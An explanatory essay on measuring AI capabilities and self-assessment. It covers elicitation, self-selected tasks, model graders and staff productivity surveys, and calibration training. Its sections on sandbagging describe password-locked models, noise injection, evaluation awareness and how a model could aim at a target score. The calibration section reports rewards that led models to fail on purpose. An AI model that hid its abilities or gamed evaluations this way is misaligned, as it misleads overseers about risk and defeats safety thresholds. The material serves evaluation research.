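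Test results affect who can use a model and for what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty. The general public can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which blocks fewer requests. A company might release a dangerous model with too little protection if a test result is too low, or block harmless work if it is too high.

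Another threshold concerns AI research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's models cross it when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic combines automated tests with outside assessments, attempts by experts to get harmful help, and trials of how much a model helps people, rather than relying on a single pass mark. It also tests several versions of a model during training. Opus 5 did about as well as the earlier Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it weaker in that field on other evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such decisions come down to "vibes" and asks what score would have put the newest model, Mythos 5.2, over CB-2.

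### Why a score is a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, unless the model had memorised the solution, made a lucky guess or benefited from a marking error. Failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may only have lacked a tool, misread an instruction or stopped too soon. A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on what a model can do.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators give it tools such as a command line, improve the instructions, allow it more time to reason and let it try again. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of the task. Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

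In its guidance on elicitation, METR (2024) advises evaluators to estimate what a model could do after moderate improvement, because someone might steal the model and modify it, and users of a popular model will try many approaches its developer never thought of. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail their particular tests. METR had not tested its recommendations and described them as reasoned guesses.

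METR's guidance distinguishes "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix that works on almost any task, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Under this guidance, evaluators should repair a spurious failure or count the attempt as a success. Several of the examples of spurious failures are errors of self-assessment. A model might say it can't use the internet when it can, assume a task contains a mistake because it looks too hard, or give up with most of its computing budget left.

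METR classes poor calibration and misjudging how much of the budget an approach will use as real failures if the errors go in different directions. Evaluators can tell a model that always underestimates itself to try anyway, but no single instruction will help if the model is sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic.

Even good elicitation can't show a model's limits if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

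### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it has a dangerous skill is easy, but the answer is a poor guide. Models tend to underestimate their general ability and overestimate their chances on particular tasks, so the direction of the likely error depends on the question. A model might falsely reassure testers by saying that it would be little help to a skilled hacker. The same model might give itself an 80% chance of breaking into a particular server and then fail, which would be a false alarm. This is an extrapolation from ordinary tasks, and Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on tasks that test dangerous capabilities.

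Asking models general questions about their ability may not even help evaluators rank them, since Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 guessed similar scores for themselves. Models also describe their own conduct too favourably, so a model's assurance that it would not misuse a skill is no more reliable than its estimate of its ability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's wishes. Readers can check Claude's arguments, so the review depends less on self-knowledge than an estimate of skill does. But Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and a model that underestimates itself might not notice if Anthropic had made that mistake.

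### Letting the model choose its tasks

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model completes at least 30% of 100 tasks. The model attempts 50 of them, succeeds at 20 and declines the rest. It has succeeded at 40% of the tasks it tried, but its score is 20%, so the developer adds no safeguards. If the model had attempted everything, its score would have been:

full score = a × s + (1 − a) × u

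Here a is the share of tasks it attempted, s is its success rate on those, and u is the success rate it would have had on the others.

| Success rate on the declined tasks | Full score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Below the threshold |
| 20% | 30% | At the threshold |
| 40% | 40% | Above the threshold |

The model's score of 20% is correct if it declined only tasks it would have failed, but its real ability is 40% if it declined tasks at random. Most models are better than chance, but not perfect, at choosing which tasks to decline, so the model's real ability is probably between these two figures. The developer can find out by making the model attempt the 50 tasks it declined. If it succeeds at 15 of them, its full score is 35%, and it needs the safeguards.

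Evaluators who want to measure ability should also avoid penalising failed attempts, because a penalty can lead even a model that assesses its own ability accurately to decline tasks it could probably do.

Current agents rarely give up on feasible tasks, so this problem is probably smaller in practice than in the example. But an agent can also lose points by stopping early, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it underestimated how much of its context window was left.

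### When overconfidence hides ability

Overconfidence can lower a score too. Suppose a model solves 25 of 100 programming tasks on the first try, and on another ten makes mistakes it would find and fix by testing its code. It would score 35% if it tested its code, but only 25% if it was sure of its work and submitted everything unchecked. Under METR's guidance, submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure, which evaluators can fix by telling the model how much budget remains and reminding it to check.

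Poor discrimination can also hide ability when a model has to choose among several attempts. Suppose it makes five independent attempts at each task, each with a 20% chance of being right. At least one attempt will be right on about 67% of the tasks (1 − 0.8⁵). If the model can't tell which attempts are right and submits one at random, it will score only 20%.

The relevant figure depends on the danger. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so 67% would be the better guide to the risk. If checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory, the model's inability to pick the right one is an obstacle, and 20% would be the better guide.

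False alarms arise when evaluators believe an overconfident model. For example, Qwen3.5-9B was confident about a server task that it never completed. Something similar could happen with biological research. Anthropic asked expert teams to work with Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz, the model tended to overestimate the originality of small changes to existing work. Someone without expertise might have believed it and concluded that the model could help develop new weapons. The graders did not, and they have yet to give any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

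A model's stated confidence can also differ from its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. Such overstatement could mislead a grader even if the model's own estimate was accurate.

### Models that write and mark tests

Evaluators often use models to check other models' work because there is too much for people to read. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, in which a model reviewed a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from partly trained and final versions of Opus 4.6, and from a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.

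A model that marks another system's work isn't assessing itself, but the line blurs when both belong to the same family. They may have learned the same false facts, in which case the marker would accept the other's mistakes. Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Fairly small marking errors can then move a score across a threshold:

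measured score = t × r + (1 − t) × w

Here t is the true score, r is the share of right answers that the marker accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose the threshold is 30%. If a model's true score is 25%, and the marker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the measured score is 31%, which is a false alarm. If the true score is 33%, and a stricter marker accepts 85% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the measured score is 29%, and the test misses the danger.

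A model that misjudges what AI can do could also design poor tests. Suppose a developer asks a model to write tasks that only a much more capable AI could complete. If the model's knowledge of AI is outdated, it may write tasks that existing systems can already do, and a high score would then be weak evidence of new dangers. The developer could catch this by trying the tasks on older models first.

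### Asking staff how much AI helps them

AI tools may speed up the research that produces better AI, so developers ask their staff how much faster the tools make them. To answer, a programmer has to estimate how long her work would have taken without AI. If she underestimates her own competence, she will overestimate how much the AI helped.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested such judgements in a trial for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, and measured its effect as:

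change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

| Judgement or measurement | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the programmers down, yet at the end they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The programmers timed their own work, which is a weakness, though they also recorded their screens most of the time. These overall figures don't show whether they underestimated their speed without AI or overestimated their speed with it.

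Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other programmers or later tools, so METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that with AI, the original programmers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

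METR thinks these figures are probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The missing cases thus differed from the rest, which is also the problem with a test in which a model chooses its own tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

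Surveys give higher figures. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and 3 times as fast. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a day, but the display may add little to her project.

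METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine the published work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR (2026) also estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times from records of seven employees' work with an AI coding tool. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, and those tasks may not have been the most valuable ones.

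### A threshold that depends on these estimates

AI developers have used staff surveys as evidence about risk. According to METR, the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants each. In a LessWrong post, wunan quotes a comment saying that heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median speedup of 2x and an average of over 3x. Wunan doubts that the true effect was that large.

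METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

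The 2025 trial shows how much such errors could matter. The programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, making them 1.25 times as fast (1 / 0.80). Their time had actually risen by 19%, making them about 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19). They had therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people who report a speedup of 2 times today are wrong by the same factor, their true speedup is about 1.3 times. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with newer tools, but a survey alone can't rule it out.

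Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the company's overall pace, which depends on computing power and other factors as well as how fast each employee works. METR therefore used a wider range of evidence when it investigated the company between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on data about models, computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

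Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling due to AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and quotes a company filing that says Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. The estimates are so close to a doubling that a survey error half as large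 as the one in the 2025 trial could change the conclusion.

Biology tests raise the same difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that in Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants on the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 on a rare-earth metals task said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but like the programmers, they were guessing what they could have done alone. If they underestimated themselves, the model will seem more dangerous than it is. A comparison group working without the model would give a better estimate of how much it helped.

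### How much can elicitation recover?

Researchers study elicitation by training a model to hide a skill unless its instructions contain a password, then trying to recover the skill without the password. Because they know what the model can really do, they can measure how much they recover:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (honest score − score while hiding)

If a model scores 70% honestly, 30% while hiding its skill and 68% after elicitation, the researchers have recovered 95% of the hidden difference.

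Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover a hidden skill. It could also reveal skills that the demonstrations didn't cover, even ones locked with different passwords. But fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations don't exist, for example because a model is better at the task than any person.

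Later work has mostly supported fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) found that it could reveal hidden skills, while adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reported better results from setting part of that activity close to its value when the model answers honestly. Across 11 models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

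Le and colleagues could also prepare their method on school science questions and then use it to recover hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. This would help evaluators who don't want to train a model on dangerous material. But the adjustment depended on how the model had come to hide its skill, so one that works on a model trained to underperform may not work on a model that has only been told to.

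*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that changing selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, revealed hidden skills and had little effect on the accuracy of honest answers. The paper still describes fine-tuning as a strong method and the most widely used one.

These experiments may be too encouraging, because a model trained to hide a skill behind a password may be easier to unlock than one that hides it for reasons of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives this warning about its own results. In that study, one team tried to identify which of ten models were underperforming on purpose. The researchers found several promising techniques only after the game, when they already knew the answers, and ten models were too few to estimate how often any technique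 would work.

Fine-tuning can also fail without deception. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task best by a method no person would use, so training it to imitate people could make it worse at the task. The model might also need more examples than the evaluators have.

These experiments tested models with hidden skills rather than ones that honestly underestimate themselves. Fine-tuning should usually work at least as well on the second kind, because the training teaches the model to do the task and doesn't require it to predict whether it can.

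### Is the model mistaken, unwilling or sandbagging?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill, wrongly believes that it does, refuses to help with something dangerous, or is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The words "I can't help with that" could come from any of these. Varying the test can help to separate them:

| Cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Lack of ability | The model still fails with better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning |
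| Honest underestimation | It succeeds when it has to try, and also declines harmless tasks that it could do |
| Refusal | It succeeds at harmless tasks that need the same skill, and a version without safeguards succeeds at the dangerous ones |
| Sandbagging | It does worse than its ability even when it tries, and does better when a low score would bring no advantage |

Fine-tuning alone can't show why a model underperformed on a test, because it can overcome underestimation, refusal and sandbagging alike. To decide whether a model needs safeguards against misuse, evaluators may only need to know that it has the skill. But to judge whether they can trust the model, they also need to know why it underperformed, because sandbagging is deceptive and underestimation is not.

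Refusal is the easiest cause to isolate because developers can test a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic did this for Opus 5.5 when it measured how well the model could run a simulated campaign of covert political influence.

Adding random noise to a model's workings may help to detect sandbagging. Noise should normally make a model worse, but *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that it consistently improved models that were instructed to underperform. Noise should not improve an honest model that fails because it lacks the ability. But it might also improve a model that underestimates its ability, if the noise disrupted the model's tendency to give up.

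Poor self-assessment could expose a sandbagging model. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model can hit a target score only if it can predict which questions it would get right. Suppose a model aims to score 50 out of 100 and predicts that it can answer every question correctly. It deliberately gets 50 questions wrong and tries its best on the others. If its real success rate is 70%, it scores 35. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice, but the evaluators would need a good idea of what an honest score would be. An underconfident model would score above its target. If it predicted a 70% success rate, it would try its best on about 71 questions to reach 50, and if its real success rate was 90%, it would score about 64.

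Evaluators can also look for evidence of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic did this when it checked the 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6, assuming that a model that often sandbagged would probably mention it sometimes. Mowshowitz doubts that this will remain true of more capable models. Anthropic reported finding no sandbagging when it monitored Opus 5's use inside the company.

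Models could behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a grading model judged that Mythos had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. The system card gives little indication of whether Mythos behaved better or worse as a result. The 43% figure is not a rate of sandbagging, because these were tests of conduct and a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

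### Should evaluators measure and never ask?

Evaluators can measure a model's performance and ignore its self-assessments. This works well when a computer can check the answers, the model has to attempt every task, and the evaluators can fine-tune it on good demonstrations. A wrong self-assessment can then do little damage. For example, if a model has to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, its score will be the same whether it predicted 30% or 80%.

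Telling an agent to keep going helps less on long projects. An agent that spends days on a research problem has to decide which approach is promising, when to abandon it and whether the result is good enough. Evaluators can't make all these decisions for it without doing much of the work themselves. METR calls it a "tradeoff" when an agent abandons approaches too easily or persists too long with hopeless ones, because correcting one tendency may cause the other.

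Measurement also becomes harder as models improve. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, together with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Better experiments could replace some of this testimony, but METR's second programming trial showed that people may refuse to work without AI even when paid.

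Evaluators should not always remove the effect of a model's self-assessment. If the danger is that a criminal will use the model, they should tell it to try again whenever it doubts itself, because the criminal can do the same. If the danger is that the model will act on its own, its judgement of what it can do is part of its ability, so tests should include it. As Barkan and colleagues note, one failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that knows in advance which steps will fail is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that doesn't.

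## What makes self-assessment more accurate?

Quick feedback on results makes people's probability estimates more accurate. Rewarding language models for reporting their confidence honestly has a similar effect, especially on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on overconfident people and models, and a method that lowers every estimate would make underestimation worse.

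### Feedback and practice in people

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981), a review of research up to 1980, called them "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years of experience in assessing probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and soon makes a similar forecast. Although she is judging the weather rather than herself, accurate self-assessment requires the same skill of matching stated probabilities to how often things happen.

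People can quickly get better at judging how likely they are to be right. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability estimates in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with only three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

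Many early experiments tested students in a single session, so they couldn't show whether the gains would last. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of tournaments in which people forecast political events. Training that took less than an hour improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

Different kinds of feedback improve different aspects of judgement. Stone and Opel (2000) had people make judgements about slides of artworks. Feedback on the accuracy of their probability estimates improved their calibration but not their discrimination. Teaching them about the art improved their discrimination but also made them more overconfident.

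Feedback can correct self-assessments that are too low as well as those that are too high, but only if people attempt the task. A student who underestimates her rank also needs to see other people's work to correct her estimate, as Kruger and Dunning's top grammar students did.

Without feedback, even a sensible person can look badly calibrated. Suppose a student will get 90% on an exam if it follows the textbook and 50% if it doesn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She should give each answer a 70% chance of being right, but afterwards she will look either 20 points underconfident or 20 points overconfident. If she learned the result of each question before answering the next, she would soon work out which kind of exam it was.

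*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) proved a general version of this. People who know all the earlier results should always expect to be calibrated, but people without feedback should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people in calibration might be misplaced.

### Why honest estimates score best

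The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people do best by being honest. If someone has a chance p of being right and states a confidence of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when she is right and q² when she is wrong. On average, it is:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her choice of q doesn't affect the last term, so she does best by stating q = p, which makes the first term zero. If she has a 90% chance of being right, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she says 90% and 0.10 if she says either 80% or 100%, so understating her chances by 10 points raises the penalty as much as overstating them by 10 points.

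Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward honesty. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and result, rather than its square, someone with a 90% chance of success would do best to say 100%. Someone with a 40% chance would do best to say 0%, understating her chances by 40 points.

The Brier score also shows when lowering confidence helps. If someone adds the same amount s to every estimate, and none of them passes 0% or 100%, then:

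change in Brier score = s² + 2 × s × confidence gap

Shifting every estimate by the same amount improves the Brier score, where lower is better, only if the shift is in the opposite direction to the gap and less than twice as large. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test and had a Brier score of 0.103. If its gap was −7 points, subtracting 10 points from every estimate would worsen its score to about 0.127, while adding 7 points would improve it to about 0.098.

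### Rewarding models for honest confidence

Developers usually train models on reasoning tasks by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty from this reward. The average reward then becomes:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model again does best by stating q = p. It then earns p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

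The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Test questions | Measure | Reward for correctness only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
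| | Calibration error (points) | 37 | 3 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of six other sets | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error (points) | 46 | 21 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of the familiar questions wrong and had a calibration error of 37 points, as expected if it assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would also have had a small calibration error, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.50. The rise to 0.69 shows that the Brier penalty did more than lower confidence by the same amount on every answer.

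When the researchers trained the model on maths problems, the penalty reduced its calibration error on similar problems from 26 points to 10, with almost no change in accuracy. But models trained with the penalty were still overconfident on unfamiliar questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that this kind of reward gives the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, so developers should check the result on new questions. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

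Damani and colleagues started with an overconfident model, so their experiment doesn't show that the method corrects underestimation. In theory it should, because the Brier penalty applies equally to overconfidence and underconfidence.

Other proper scoring rules penalise errors in one direction more than the other. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them, including one that gives a model with stated confidence q a score of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The model still does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right, but it loses more by overstating that chance than by understating it by the same amount. If the chance is 70%, the model loses an average of 0.13 points by saying 90% and only 0.05 by saying 50%. Under the Brier penalty, it would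 lose 0.04 in either case.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with these rewards. Rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less confident models, except in one set of runs where many answers were in the wrong format. A developer whose model already underestimates itself should therefore avoid such a reward, and might try one that penalizes underconfidence more.

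A badly designed reward can also lower a model's performance. If developers use the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues used only this penalty, accuracy fell almost to zero.

In another experiment, researchers rewarded right answers but counted the Brier penalty twice, which makes the average reward for an honest model p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by failing on purpose. On one question set, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model sometimes just answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A calibration test wouldn't reveal this, because the model's low confidence matches its low performance.

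Marking errors could also train a model to underestimate itself. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, but the program that marks them rejects one in ten right answers because of their wording. The model would earn the most reward by stating 81% confidence. Damani and colleagues counted an answer to the paragraph questions as right only if it exactly matched the expected text, so their model may have learned to account for some of these rejections.

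### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Training can also teach a model to estimate its chance of success before it answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to do this for multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73.

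Part of this rise may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. They asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity. The trained models could also no longer answer questions, so a developer would need to keep the original model.

Yax and colleagues found that the models had learned to use two different signals. On questions close to the training data, their confidence followed their accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed the consistency of their answers, which the researchers defined as:

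consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain to choose the same one every time. A model can be consistently wrong. If it gives one wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

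For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on arithmetic questions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test used problems that closely resembled those in training, while the medical test covered separate fields such as ophthalmology. Confidence also followed consistency when models trained on arithmetic answered questions about science or medicine.

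On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy when it consistently chose a wrong answer, and slightly underestimated it when its accuracy was middling. Its reliance on consistency could explain both errors. For example, a model that assigns a 60% probability to the right option and divides the rest equally among three others has a consistency of only 20%.

People may rely on a similar signal. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian (2021), in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

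### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models how they behave in general. They showed each model groups of yes-or-no questions and trained it to state how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct figure came from the model's own earlier answers. They then tested how well each model could predict its bias towards saying "yes" in 40 new categories of question.

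The training improved the models' predictions but also changed their behaviour. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour changed little, and the correlation between its predicted and actual bias rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed much more, and its correlation rose from 0.46 to either 0.74 or 0.93, depending on whether its predictions are compared with its behaviour before or after the training. A developer who trains a model to give higher estimates of its ability would therefore need to retest that ability afterwards.

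The gains were also narrow. The training didn't consistently help models predict their accuracy in different academic subjects. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's success rate rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

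Showing a model its past results, without further training, may mainly make it more cautious, as it did in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. The added caution helped overconfident models, but it would have hurt a model that was already declining work it could do.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

A cheaper remedy is to change the question. Xu and colleagues showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then had them answer the questions in a separate request. They call this answer-free confidence estimation. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, calibration error was much lower than when models gave an answer and a confidence together:

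| Model | Answer and confidence together | Confidence without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27 points | 14 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33 points | 14 points |
| GPT-4o | 23 points | 13 points |

On easy questions, the method made two of the models less well calibrated. Llama 3 answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Confidence can exceed 90% accuracy by at most 10 points, so much of this error must have come from confidence estimates that were too low. Claude's error on the same subject rose from 4.2 to 17.1 points, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

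Confidence can also become too low on hard questions. On 100 obscure factual questions, GPT-4o expected to get 25% right when it estimated its confidence without answering, but it got 36%. When it gave its answers and confidence together, its average confidence was 87%, but it got only 31% right.

Asking Llama and Claude to estimate their chances of being right without answering seems mainly to lower their confidence, since their estimates still varied little with difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates became more sensitive to difficulty. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer may distract a model from judging its chances, but they say the mechanism is unclear.

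Asking about something other than confidence may better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiments, models' ratings of their effort or ability often predicted mistakes better than their confidence did. On standard tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC about 8 to 10 points higher than confidence did, on a 100-point scale. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results.

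Effort ratings also helped models decide which hard questions to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28% of these questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of those it chose to answer, or 39% if it first considered how much effort a question would take. But the ratings can make a model look underconfident, as Claude's did on the standard tasks, so developers should use them to rank questions and set the level of confidence from measured results.

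### Outside predictions and direct tests

Other models' results can predict a model's strengths better than the model can. On Blandfort and Pawar's skill test, the methods had the following correlations with a model's real accuracy in different academic subjects:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's accuracy on newly written questions | 0.01 |
| The model's own estimate from a description | 0.06 |
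| Its estimate after seeing its results in other subjects | 0.10 |
| Another model's estimate from the same results | 0.19 |
| Its own estimate after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The average of other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' real accuracy | 0.83 |

Across all nine tests, a model's estimate from a description added no detectable information beyond other models' results. Its estimate after seeing the exact questions added a little.

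Outside predictions can correlate highly with actual performance and still be too low. Suppose older models average 60% in law and 80% in biology, and a new model scores 75% and 95%. Predictions based on the older models' averages would rank the two subjects correctly but underestimate the new model by 15 points in each.

A developer can correct this by testing the new model in a few subjects and adding the average difference to the predictions for the rest:

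prediction = older models' score in the subject + (new model's average − older models' average in the tested subjects)

This assumes that the new model's advantage is about the same in every subject. If its advantage is much larger in biology than in law, the correction will be too small for biology and too large for law.

Testing a model on the actual task can show whether it underestimated itself. Suppose a model predicts a 60% success rate, then succeeds at 80 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so its true success rate is probably between 72% and 88%, and the prediction was clearly too low. If it had succeeded at 8 of only 10 tasks, the standard error would be about 13 points, and the prediction could still be right.

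Test tasks have to resemble the real ones closely. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new questions from a description of each subject, but results on these questions didn't show which of the original subjects a model would find hard. Evaluators also need to elicit a model's abilities well, or they may mistake a missing tool for a missing skill.

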